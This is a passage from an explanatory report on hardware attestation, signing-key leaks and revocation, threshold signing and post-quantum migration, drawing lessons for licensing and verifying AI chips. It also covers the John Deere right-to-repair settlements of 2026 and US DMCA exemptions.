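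Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak, though it also considers how many devices are affected, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. A-SIT Plus cites community reports that keys sold on the black market often last between a few days and two weeks, and it doubts some sellers' claims that their keys last for months or years. The keys with short lifetimes are used by many people, which makes them easier to spot, so a key that one careful person kept private could last longer.

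A-SIT Plus argues that the leaks do little harm in most cases. A criminal who wants to defraud thousands of bank customers will find phishing cheaper than a steady supply of fresh keys. The leaks are more useful to people who alter their own phones. That is somewhat reassuring for a bank, but not for a regulator, because the owner is the person it is trying to check.

Google is replacing factory keys with short-lived certificates that it issues to phones over the internet, so it can revoke one phone's certificate without affecting the rest of the batch. Android Developers says that the leaks affect only the older method, and that phones launched with Android 16 support only the new one. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* confirms that phones with the new method switched entirely to a new root certificate on 10 April 2026. Older phones with factory keys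 cannot switch, so apps must keep accepting the old root or turn their owners away.

### Honest phones that fail the check

Attestation can also exclude people who aren't hiding anything. GrapheneOS is a privacy-focused version of Android that owners install themselves. *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that GrapheneOS users cannot pay with Google Wallet. About 35 per cent of them are in North America, where there are few alternatives. In *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026), the project complains that the banking app Revolut shuts out some GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, released in 2018.

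According to GrapheneOS, Revolut cites security, but the real issue is the enforcement of Google Play licensing. Many apps ask a Google service called Play Integrity for a verdict instead of examining the phone's attestation themselves. Play Integrity replaced SafetyNet, which Google fully shut down in January 2025 (Consumer Rights Wiki, *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems*, 2026). GrapheneOS says that apps could use Android's standard hardware attestation and add GrapheneOS's signing keys to the list they accept.

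GrapheneOS is right that a phone can use hardware attestation to prove exactly which system it runs, but an app's developer can still refuse it. Meanwhile, an owner with a leaked key may get an altered phone through the same check. A similar policy for AI chips could lock out a university that had openly modified its software while accepting a smuggler who presented the expected hashes.

### Proving that a machine is in a known data centre

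A verifier can choose to accept reports only from machines in places where physical attacks are unlikely, but ordinary reports don't give a location. The Ritual engineer notes that a report from a server at a typical hosting company looks the same as one "produced in an attacker's garage". Rezabek and colleagues designed a system that adds a second report.

1. The main processor signs its usual report of the software it has loaded.
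2. A security module, whose key the data centre's operator has vouched for, signs a separate report of how the system started.
3. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements that appear in both reports, to establish that they come from the same machine.

They built this on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record all the measurements it needs. If the second report is unreliable, the verifier still has the first and is no worse off.

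Simpler versions exist. Amazon and Microsoft already sign statements that a program is running in their clouds. Intel has published a way for any operator to sign for individual processors, but the Ritual engineer found that the tools were not yet available. A group of blockchain projects sends people to confirm where particular processors are, which is hard to do at scale.

Each version depends on trusting whoever runs the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the operator as a third party with no interest in cheating. That assumption is reasonable if a regulator is checking a start-up that rents its chips from a large cloud company, but it is circular if the AI company being checked owns the data centre, because the company would be vouching for itself.

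A government could also order an operator to cooperate. The Ritual engineer raises this concern about secret US demands for records, which numbered more than 11,000 in 2023. Tampering with servers would go well beyond handing over records, but countries that signed an AI treaty would presumably expect each other's data centres to obey their own governments.

### Inspections, seals and fresh keys

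Chuang and colleagues suggest that a verifier could accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. A regulator with a register of AI chips could do the same, and could investigate if one chip's key seemed to be in use at two sites. Someone would have to visit the sites to check the register.

Inspectors would not need to examine every machine. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 servers and its owner has tampered with 100. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one tampered server. If the owner has tampered with only 10, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Missing all 10 could be serious, because Chuang and colleagues found that a key from one machine could sign reports for others.

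These figures also hold only if tampering leaves a visible trace. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes, and a copied key keeps working after the attacker's equipment is gone. Inspectors would therefore need seals or enclosures that show whether anyone has opened a server since their last visit. A flexHEG enclosure would also erase the keys if someone tampered with it, but Petrie and colleagues expect strong versions to take several years. Researchers are also working on chips that don't store a key but recreate it when needed from tiny physical differences in the silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The Ritual engineer says this part of the work alone is a four-year programme.

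Short-lived keys are available now and work well against leaks and theft, because a copied key soon becomes useless. They help less against an owner who still has the machine and can try to extract the next key. If a chip derives its new keys from a permanent secret, as AMD's do, those keys are only as safe as that secret. Petrie's licence blocks mostly avoid the problem by holding only a public key, but they can't report what software a chip is running.

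### Where a report is worth relying on

| Setting | Who could tamper | What a passing report is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centre run by an independent company | An insider, or a government through the operator | Good evidence of what software is running, if the hardware has no known software-only break and the operator confirms the location |
| Guarded data centre run by the party under oversight | The owner | Weak alone; fairly good with seals and inspections |
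| Unguarded data centre | The operator, or anyone who gets in | Little more than the operator's word |
| Home | The owner | Useful against mass fraud, poor against a determined owner |
| Field | The owner, or a thief | Useful for managing an honest owner's machines; one machine's key should not work for others |

The home and field ratings depend on how much a single forgery can do. A block of flats that admits licensed delivery robots can probably accept the risk that somebody will spend $1,000 and some expert time to get one fake robot inside, because there are cheaper ways to get in.

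$1,000 is negligible for an AI cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If the owner also controls the building, a regulator should treat the cluster's reports as the owner's signed declarations, which are useful but need auditing.

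## What happens when signing keys leak, are stolen or expire?

A leaked licence-signing key is worse than a leaked attestation key, because a thief can use it to forge licences for the whole fleet. The manufacturer might not notice the forgeries, since they never pass through its servers. Sealing and inspecting the machines doesn't help if the thief took the key from the manufacturer's offices.

Companies have lost control of important keys in quite different ways, and some could repair the damage much more easily than others.

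| Case | What went wrong | What the key controlled | Length of exposure | Could the maker withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Sony signed in a way that gave the key away | Which programs the console accepted | From about 2006 | Only for later software |
| Nvidia, 2022 | Hackers stole two code-signing certificates with their keys | Whether Windows trusted a driver as Nvidia's | Still usable years after the certificates expired | Partly, at the cost of blocking old drivers |
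| MSI, 2023 | A ransomware group stole keys | Start-up firmware on PCs from several makers | The life of the PCs | Not where the hardware fixes the key |
| Microsoft cloud, 2023 | Hackers obtained a key, nobody knows how | Logins to email accounts | At least six weeks of known misuse | Yes |
| PKfail, 2024 | PC makers shipped test keys | Who could change a PC's start-up settings | About 12 years across all models | Yes, with a firmware update |
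| AMD microcode, 2025 | A signature check relied on a published example key | Low-level instructions inside processors | About eight years | AMD could correct the check |
| PlayStation 5, 2025 | Someone reportedly published secrets stored in the consoles | Loading of start-up software | The life of the consoles | Only in new consoles |
| eMudhra, 2026 | A faulty script made keys guessable | Certificates for any website | Over 17 months | Within hours in major browsers, more slowly elsewhere |

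### How the keys got out

In December 2010, four years after the PlayStation 3's release, researchers announced that they could calculate its signing key from software Sony had already published, without breaking into Sony. The signature scheme needs a new random number for every signature, and Sony had reused one. Sony could use new keys for later software, but it could not simply reject the old key, because the games it had already sold depended on it.

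The PlayStation 5 leak, reported on 31 December 2025, involved a different kind of secret. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* describes keys burned into the processor, which the console uses when it loads its start-up software. Someone who has them can decrypt that software and look for mistakes in it. This makes a jailbreak easier to develop, but the keys alone don't jailbreak the console. If the leak is genuine, Sony can change the keys only in consoles it hasn't made yet.

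The MSI keys were part of 1.5 terabytes of data stolen from the company. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that more than 100 MSI products relied on the stolen keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a PC's start-up firmware. Another stolen key was also used in products from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies, so a theft from one manufacturer exposed its competitors' customers. Boot Guard keys had already leaked with Lenovo firmware code in 2022, and another set came to light in 2025 in a firmware package from the laptop maker Clevo.

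PKfail arose without a theft, because some PC makers never replaced the test keys that a supplier, AMI, provided with their firmware, although the certificates were marked "DO NOT TRUST". Matrosov and Pagani found test keys in 10 per cent of 80,000 firmware images spanning more than a decade. The secret half of one key was on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for about six months in 2023. By the time they spoke, Matrosov and Pagani had found no new firmware with the problem in 2025.

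Google researchers found a way to create microcode updates that AMD processors accepted as genuine, even though AMD's signing key never leaked. Microcode is the low-level instructions inside a processor. The processors also used a second key to check these updates, which AMD had taken from an example in a NIST publication. The researchers noticed this in an old processor and found that AMD had reused the key for several generations.

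Microsoft's case is the most alarming because the company has so much experience managing signing keys. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's 2024 report found that hackers linked to China had used a Microsoft signing key created in 2016 to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department. Microsoft should have retired the key in 2021, but it had stopped replacing such keys after a replacement caused an outage. It never established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft was still able to make the key useless within about two weeks of the State Department's warning, because its own servers checked the logins. An AI chip manufacturer would have to change which keys millions of chips accept, and those chips would be on other people's premises.

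### Why a key fixed in hardware cannot be replaced

On a PC with Boot Guard, the manufacturer stores a hash of its public key in fuses, which nobody can reset. Matrosov and Pagani say this is why PCs are still vulnerable to leaks from years ago. The fuses are meant to stop an attacker from replacing the key, but they also stop the manufacturer from doing so.

A chip could instead accept a signed instruction to change its key. But if the old key signs that instruction, a thief with a copy can sign one too, and the chip cannot distinguish the thief's instruction from the manufacturer's. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate replacement key, which it keeps offline and uses only to sign these instructions. A key used once in five years is much easier to guard than one that signs licences every day. The chip must still hold the public half of the replacement key in hardware, and if the private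 half leaks, the manufacturer has no higher key with which to replace it.

Some chips leave the factory with several public keys and a fuse for retiring each one. A manufacturer with four keys could retire three after separate leaks and still sign with the fourth, provided that it kept the private keys in different places.

Either method works only if the owner lets the instruction through. A hostile owner with a stolen licence key will block it, so revocation is least reliable on the machines the manufacturer wants to stop.

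Replacing a stolen licence key can stop legitimate machines by accident. Suppose a manufacturer tells 100,000 delivery robots to switch to a new key, and 2 per cent miss the instruction because they are in storage or have a poor connection. Those 2,000 robots will reject every new licence and stop within a week. The manufacturer can avoid this by issuing licences under both keys for a few months, but any robot that still accepts the old key will also accept licences the thief signs with it.

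Petrie, who proposes an off-switch for AI chips, prefers to build the public key into the circuits themselves, partly because a key written after manufacture would be easier to set wrongly, by accident or on purpose. But if the matching private key leaked, nobody could revoke it on chips already built.

### Revoking eight keys in October 2026

The largest signing-key incident of 2026 illustrates how fast revocation can be. On 17 October a researcher reported that eight keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate issuer, were weak enough to work out from public data. Anyone who worked them out could have issued a certificate for any website. According to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026), Google received the report at 18:05 and Chrome was blocking the six website issuers by 19:45. Mozilla took just under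 three hours for Firefox. According to Keyfactor's *eMudhra CA Key Compromise* (2026), eMudhra says it revoked all eight within 14 hours of discovery.

Chrome and Firefox could react so quickly because both regularly download lists of certificates to reject. Other software took longer. The developers of the programming language Go released a fix three days later, but The Hacker News' *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026) notes that the fix protects an application only after somebody rebuilds it. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked private keys for eight CA certificates* warned that billions of older devices and installations might remain vulnerable. An AI chip would resemble those devices more than Chrome, because it would receive a list of revoked keys only if its owner passed one on.

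The lists of start-up programs that PCs must refuse to run can also differ. In July 2024 Microsoft added some programs with a known security hole to its list, but the industry's master list didn't include them. Matrosov and Pagani found that PCs relying on the master list stayed exposed for about six months. Attackers take advantage of such gaps. MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities*, part of a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes a group that has used revoked code-signing certificates.

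Revocation harms honest users fairly often. In October 2026, GoDaddy revoked 404,607 website certificates over policy errors, which affected some Gibraltar government sites (Ahmed, 2026, *GoDaddy Revokes 404,607 SSL Certificates After Policy Errors*). Earlier that year, a faulty update to Microsoft's antivirus software removed valid DigiCert certificates from people's computers (DigiCert, 2026, *Certificate Management 05-04-2026*). These mistakes were easy to fix, because a website can get a new certificate in minutes and Microsoft could restore the ones it had removed. But the owner of a chip with a revoked key that can't be changed might have to buy another chip.

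### When Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates expired

Keys also expire. For years, Secure Boot on most Windows PCs relied on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011. The first of these expired in June 2026 and the last in October. Microsoft had replacement certificates from 2023 ready, and nearly every owner wanted the change to succeed.

It was still a complicated job, because each level of a PC's keys controls changes to the one below.

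1. A list in the PC's firmware holds the certificates whose software may start the machine.
2. A change to that list needs a signature from a key exchange key, and one of those belongs to Microsoft.
3. A new key exchange key needs a signature from the platform key, which belongs to the PC's manufacturer.

Microsoft therefore needed the cooperation of the manufacturers, including for models they had stopped selling. (On a PC with one of the leaked PKfail keys, a stranger could have signed the change as well.)

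Microsoft told owners that PCs without the new certificates would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would miss later protections for the start-up process, such as new entries on the list of blocked programs. They could start without the new certificates because PCs generally don't check the old ones' expiry dates at start-up. If they did, every PC that had missed the change would have stopped working.

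Ignoring expiry dates seems to be common. Matrosov and Pagani looked at the certificates for one Intel start-up component and found that 68 per cent had expired, which they call bad practice but not a vulnerability. Expired certificates did become a vulnerability after hackers stole two from Nvidia in 2022. These had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working, and criminals used them to sign malware.

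Manufacturers have mostly avoided strict enforcement of expiry because they don't want to stop their customers' machines. A licence scheme for AI chips would have to enforce expiry every time, including when the manufacturer was late with a replacement.

### Keeping the key safe

Even a small yearly risk adds up over the life of a machine. If a signing key had a 1 per cent chance of compromise each year, the chance of at least one compromise in ten years would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. Nobody knows the true rate for a well-run authority. Given three Boot Guard leaks between 2022 and 2025, 1 per cent would be optimistic for a careless one.

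The usual protection is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer that stores a key and signs with it on request without releasing it. Petrie recommends certified modules. eMudhra had them too, and says they worked correctly throughout. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) traces the problem to an exercise on 30 April 2025, in which staff created 16 keys and practised moving them between modules from different makers. The staff's own script read the keys out into an ordinary computer's memory, and one faulty line cut eight of them to a single byte each, so each had only 256 possible values and the smallest was the number 4.

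Two rounds of audits missed the weak keys because they still produced valid signatures. Some signatures failed in June 2025, but the company responded by signing again with the weak keys. It revoked the other eight keys in November 2026 because it couldn't show that it had handled them properly while they were in the computer's memory.

A security module also signs whatever an authorized system submits. In April 2026 an intruder sent DigiCert's customer support a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, then obtained codes for collecting code-signing certificates, according to SANS, a security training organisation. *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that 27 certificates were wrongly issued, 60 were revoked, and an outside researcher raised the alarm. The intruder didn't need DigiCert's signing key, because DigiCert signed the certificates itself.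 A server that renews robot licences automatically would have the same weakness.

### Sharing a key among several holders

Under threshold signing, a set number of separate key holders must cooperate to produce a signature. The method builds on the fact that three points fix a curve of the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Suppose the secret key is 7 and the curve is *y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*². Five holders each receive one point, with *x* from 1 to 5, so their values are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three holders can work out the curve and find that it gives 7 when *x* is 0. Two holders can't, because many curves pass through their two points. Real schemes use enormous numbers and remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key. They also let each holder contribute part of the signature, so that nobody assembles the whole key. The result is an ordinary signature, so the chip needs no new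 circuits.

Splitting the key into shares also protects against losing it. Petrie suggests keeping encrypted backups in different places, but each backup of a whole key is another thing to steal. With shares, requiring more holders to take part makes theft of the key less likely but loss more likely. The table illustrates this by assuming that each of five holders has a 10 per cent chance of having their share stolen and a 10 per cent chance of losing it.

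| Holders needed to sign | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five shares reduces both risks from 10 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but only if the holders fail independently. eMudhra's eight keys all failed together because one script had handled them. A 2 per cent chance of a shared flaw that exposed all five shares would raise the risk of theft to 2.8 per cent, and adding more holders would hardly reduce it. The holders would need different equipment and software, and preferably different employers.

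Sharing a signing key among several holders is also awkward for routine renewals. A fleet of 100,000 robots needs 100,000 licences a day, too many for the holders to review by hand. If their computers approve every request automatically, an intruder who can submit requests gets licences from all of them. It makes more sense for the holders to approve rare decisions, such as a new software version or a replacement key, and to let a server with its own short-lived key handle renewals. A thief who copied the server's key could then use it for only a few days. This depends on the expiry working. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a service that signs software using short-lived certificates. The flaw could let someone with one stolen login token gain permanent signing access.

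Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips share a key, one stolen key unlocks them all, but if they are split into 100 equal batches, it unlocks 10,000. That is still enough for the secret project that Petrie wants to stop, so 1,000 batches would be better. More keys also make it more likely that at least one will leak. If each of 100 keys had an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise per year, the chance of losing at least one in a year would be 63 per cent. The average number of exposed chips would stay the same, but losing all of them at once would become very unlikely, unless the manufacturer stored the keys together.

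None of this lets a manufacturer detect a theft. Browsers partly solve this problem with public logs. Chrome rejects a website certificate unless it appears in them, so after the eMudhra report Google could search the logs and establish that nobody had used the six website keys against Chrome's users. A chip could similarly require a log operator's signature on each licence, so that a thief would have to steal the operator's key as well or leave a public record.

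### If the signature algorithm fails

All these precautions protect the secret key, so they don't help if somebody finds a way to forge signatures from the public key alone.

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which most devices use. Nobody has built one, but some of today's chips may still be in use when somebody does.

Attacks on RSA keys using ordinary computers have also been improving, with help from AI. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude to break an 896-bit RSA key, 16 days after the previous record, according to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reported a practical forgery against 1,024-bit keys. By November Google DeepMind's agents had reduced the resources needed for such forgeries,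 according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits remain secure, although the forgery result lowers the estimated margin for some uses of them, according to TechSpot. Standards bodies had abandoned 1,024-bit keys years earlier, but devices with one in read-only memory are still exposed.

The danger from the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December is less clear, because the details are still secret. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, says the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect NIST's new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to this kind of cryptography by mid-2027, several years early.

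Anthropic has also found a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature scheme. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, concludes that the attack is very far from practical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group expects the attack to improve, though not necessarily enough to matter, and recommends continuing the move to the new standards. NIST (2026) also remains confident in them.

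Hardware is the hardest part of the move to quantum-resistant algorithms. The US National Security Agency warns that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, so a wrong choice could mean replacing the equipment (*NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*, release carried by Design & Reuse). New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The deadline for digital signatures in the government's other important systems is 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

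Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, which the authorizer would eventually need to replace with a quantum-resistant scheme such as ML-DSA. The smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve one. For a chip with 10,000 security blocks, each renewal would grow from 640 kilobytes to about 24 megabytes, which a data centre could easily handle. The chip's 10,000 signature-checking circuits would probably have to grow too.

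Signatures built only from hash functions are a more conservative choice, because a device that checks signatures already depends on a hash function. However, some versions use up part of the key with each signature. Reusing a part is a mistake similar to Sony's and makes forgery possible.

CIRG recommends combining signature schemes that rest on different mathematics. If a chip accepts a licence signed under either of two algorithms, the manufacturer can switch between them without changing the hardware, but a forger needs to break only the weaker one. A chip that requires both signatures forces the forger to break both algorithms, but the manufacturer can no longer issue valid licences if it loses either key.

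## What did locked tractors show, and how did repair law respond?

A manufacturer that keeps its keys secure can still lose control of its machines, because a court or legislature can require it to give others access. For years, John Deere, the American farm equipment maker, let only its own dealers have the software needed for many repairs. In 2026 it settled two antitrust cases by agreeing to let farmers and independent mechanics have that software too.

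### What farmers could not repair

Small computers called electronic control units run much of a modern tractor. According to a case summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, alleged that only Deere's full repair program, Service ADVISOR, could reprogram these units and recalibrate engines, and that only authorized dealers could have it. The FTC said farmers could buy a weaker version that did not reprogram anything, gave a partial diagnosis and lacked Deere's database of known faults.

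Some replacement parts need pairing, which means the manufacturer's software has to register the new part, even a genuine one, before the machine will work with it. A farmer could therefore do all the mechanical work and still have a tractor that didn't run. Kevin Kenney, a repair campaigner in Nebraska, told Vice's Motherboard in 2017 that an independent mechanic could fit a new transmission, but the tractor could not then be driven out of the workshop. Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to come and authorize the part. Pairing gates whether the machine runs, and in this case permission came from a dealer with the right software.

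The fee is often small compared with the cost of waiting. Suppose a farmer has 1,500 acres of maize ready to harvest, at 180 bushels an acre, and loses 1 per cent of it for each day the combine harvester stands idle. That is 2,700 bushels a day, or $10,800 at $4 a bushel. Real losses vary a lot, since a dry week may cost almost nothing and one storm may flatten the crop. The FTC said in its complaint, as DRG News (2025) reported, that Deere's restrictions kept farmers from planting, spraying and harvesting at the best times for yield, and from using their own labour for repairs. The consumer group US PIRG estimated in 2023 that breakdowns cost American farmers $3 billion a year in lost time, but based this on a survey of only 53 farmers.

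### Unofficial software and a public jailbreak

Motherboard's 2017 report described American farmers buying cracked copies of Deere's repair programs, many of them from Eastern Europe, on online forums. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a motoring journalist who also says that farmers resorted to hacking their own equipment to get it running again. Farmers whose combines break down during harvest have an obvious motive, whereas people dispute the motives of console hackers.

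In August 2022 an Australian researcher known as Sick Codes demonstrated a jailbreak of a Deere tractor's display computer at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The jailbreak gave him full control of the computer, which he used to play a farm-themed version of the video game *Doom*. Wired reported at the time that the jailbreak took months of work and physical access to the computer's circuit board. A farmer could not easily do it in a field, and it did not let anyone take over tractors remotely. But it showed that Deere's customers might one day have a tool that Deere had not approved.

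The cracked programs also created a safety risk. Deere's lock was supposed to keep unapproved software off machines that weigh many tonnes, but it gave honest owners a reason to install software from anonymous sellers. Farmers would have had little reason to take that risk if they could have bought the genuine tool at a sensible price.

### When the lock worked for the owner

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that the owners tracked some of it by GPS as it travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, and that the thieves then could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely.

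The lock made valuable machines useless after they were taken across a border without permission, which is what defenders of such locks hope one on an AI chip would do. The dealership that owned the machines also wanted them stopped.

The evidence is thin, though, because CNN relied on a businessman it did not name. He also said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. Even if the consultants failed, the thieves could sell the harvesters for parts. The story also worried some repair campaigners, because a company that can disable stolen harvesters in Chechnya can presumably disable harvesters that farmers have paid for.

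### What Deere agreed to in 2026

Farmers first sued Deere in 2022, and the FTC followed in January 2025, eventually with five states as co-plaintiffs. Judge Iain Johnston of the federal court in northern Illinois handled both cases.

Deere argued that it could not monopolize repairs because independent dealers carried them out. Judge Johnston rejected this in June 2025. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Johnston held that the question was whether Deere could control prices or exclude competitors, and that the FTC had alleged enough to show it could, because Deere alone decided who could use the software. He also noted that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not have understood what these would cost them over its life. The ruling only let the case proceed, but its reasoning matters for any manufacturer that holds the keys to machines it has sold,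 because controlling permission can count as controlling the market even if other companies do the work.

Deere settled with the farmers in April 2026 and with the FTC and the states in July.

| | Farmers' class settlement | FTC and state settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 April 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Money | $99 million for people who paid dealers for certain repairs | $1 million towards the five states' costs |
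| Repair tools | Digital tools for large farm equipment, for 10 years | Tools equivalent to the dealers', for Deere farm equipment that depends on electronics, for 10 years |
| Farmers' own claims | Anyone who stays in the class gives up the covered claims | Unaffected |
| Court approval | Preliminary on 18 May; final approval still outstanding in early December | Needs the judge's signature; still pending in late July |

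Neither deal had final approval as of those dates. Deere has promised to comply with the FTC settlement while it waits for the judge's approval. But the FTC notes that such an order has the force of law only once the judge signs it. Until then, Deere cannot be held in contempt of court for violating it.

The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, would let farmers and independent mechanics replace and reprogram control units, calibrate machines to factory specifications and search Deere's database of known faults. By the end of 2026, they would also be able to reprogram a machine offline. Deere would have to let them disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" where a repair requires it.

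Deere would also have to share any new repair tool once more than half of its US dealer locations had it. Without this rule, Deere could comply in 2026 and then move the important functions to a new program in 2027. Prices would have to be fair and reasonable, judged by seven factors, including what dealers pay and what farmers can afford. Deere would have to tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. If Deere broke the order, the judge could extend it beyond ten years.

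Deere doesn't own all the software in its machines. An engine maker, which the proposed order calls only "Company A", supplies engines for a limited number of Deere models, and Deere needs its approval before it can let farmers clear certain fault codes or reprogram those engines' control units. Deere must make "reasonable best efforts" to get that approval, and then has 90 days to provide the functions. The proposed order provides no fallback if Company A refuses. A manufacturer can't always give owners control of a machine it built, because its suppliers may have locks of their own.

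The settlement would cover even emissions controls. When a diesel engine's pollution controls fail, the engine may restrict its own operation until somebody fixes the fault and resets it. Willie Cade, a long-standing repair campaigner, had complained that Deere prevented emissions repairs by withholding the necessary software, according to Northern Ag Network (2025). The settlement would require Deere to supply the reset, but only in connection with a repair. It would not require Deere to break other laws, so the Clean Air Act still applies.

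### Was it enough?

Farmers have criticized the class settlement much more harshly than the FTC's. *John Deere Settlement* (2026), from the advocacy group Farm Action, says lawyers could take up to $45 million in fees and $6 million in expenses. That would leave at most $48 million for more than 200,000 farmers, or about $240 each if they all claimed. Payments depend on hours of dealer labour and exclude overpayments for parts, although farmers who stay in the class also give up their covered claims about parts. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports a higher estimate from Cade of $395 each, which assumes lower legal costs. Cade says even that is less than the cost of a single dealer visit for a typical 500-acre farm.

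The lawyers argue that $99 million is a good result for such a case. The journalist whom Tsai quotes reports that it would cover 26 to 53 per cent of the alleged overcharges, compared with a typical 5 to 15 per cent. Those percentages imply alleged overcharges of between $187 million and $381 million.

The repair records are also in dispute. Martin (2026) reports in *Farmer Seeks Delay in John Deere Settlement Deadlines* that Jared Wilson, a Missouri farmer, checked the claims data for his own farm and 12 others. He alleges missing invoices, duplicates and repairs charged to farmers who had already sold the machine. He asked the court to pause the deadlines, and a hearing was due on 4 December. Cade had complained earlier that the payments depend on data that only Deere holds. Because Deere runs the only authorized repair system, it also keeps the best evidence of what it charged.

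The FTC settlement had a warmer reception. 404 Media says it has "actual legal teeth", unlike Deere's earlier voluntary agreements with farm groups, which had few or no means of enforcement. Nathan Proctor of US PIRG called it much better than the class deal. 404 Media also notes that farmers can still sue Deere on their own, though this does little for a farmer who stays in the class and gives up those claims.

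Lipton (2026), in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair*, reports questions about why the government did not go to trial. Ferguson (2026), the FTC's chairman, had opposed filing the suit because doing so interrupted settlement talks. A settlement gives farmers the tools sooner, which matters if the next harvest is three months away. But it leaves no ruling that Deere broke the law, so it does not bind other manufacturers that reserve their repair software for dealers. It also does not cover all of Deere's machines, because a separate suit over its construction and forestry equipment continues, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*.

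Deere admits no wrongdoing. Raza (2026), in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, reports that Deere had called the FTC's suit baseless and denied that the way it distributed its tools harmed competition. In John Deere's *Deere & Company Reaches Settlement in Repair Services Antitrust Litigation* (2026), a company vice-president says that Deere is committed to giving customers and other repairers access to repair resources. Deere had launched a subscription tool for them, Operations Center Pro Service, in August 2025, before either settlement.

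A year later the tool had about 1,000 daily users, according to a Wired article that Tsai quotes. I think the number is low because the tool is new and poorly known, as Wired also found, and because farmers need it only when something breaks. That seems more likely than that few farmers want to repair their own machines.

### Permission to break a lock, but not to sell the tools

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed the law in 1998 mainly to stop people from copying films and music, but software is also a copyrighted work, so the ban can cover the locks on a tractor's software.

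The act prohibits breaking the lock. It separately prohibits making, selling or providing tools and services designed mainly for breaking it, and anyone who does this deliberately for profit risks up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can grant exemptions, but only from the first prohibition.

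- **Phones.** An exemption from 2006 let owners unlock a phone to use it with another network. It lapsed for new phones in 2013, and after a public outcry Congress restored it in 2014. Since 2010 owners have also been able to jailbreak a phone to run software they choose.
- **Vehicles.** In 2015 the Librarian allowed owners of cars and tractors to break locks for diagnosis, repair and lawful modification. Deere had opposed this, arguing that a buyer gets only an implied licence to use the software for the life of the vehicle. The first version required owners to do the work themselves, and the 2018 version dropped that condition.
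- **Other devices.** The 2021 exemptions covered the repair of most consumer devices, though for game consoles they covered only the disc drive. In 2024 the Librarian added commercial kitchen equipment in shops and restaurants. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

A farmer can therefore legally bypass the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a company that sells the farmer a program designed to break the lock may be committing an offence. Very few farmers can write such a program themselves, so the exemption alone is little help to most of them. Since 2018 a mechanic has arguably been allowed to break the lock for a farmer, but the Copyright Office warned that this might still count as providing a banned service.

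The settlements matter more to most farmers than the exemptions do, because the settlements require Deere to supply a tool, while an exemption only removes a penalty for using one.

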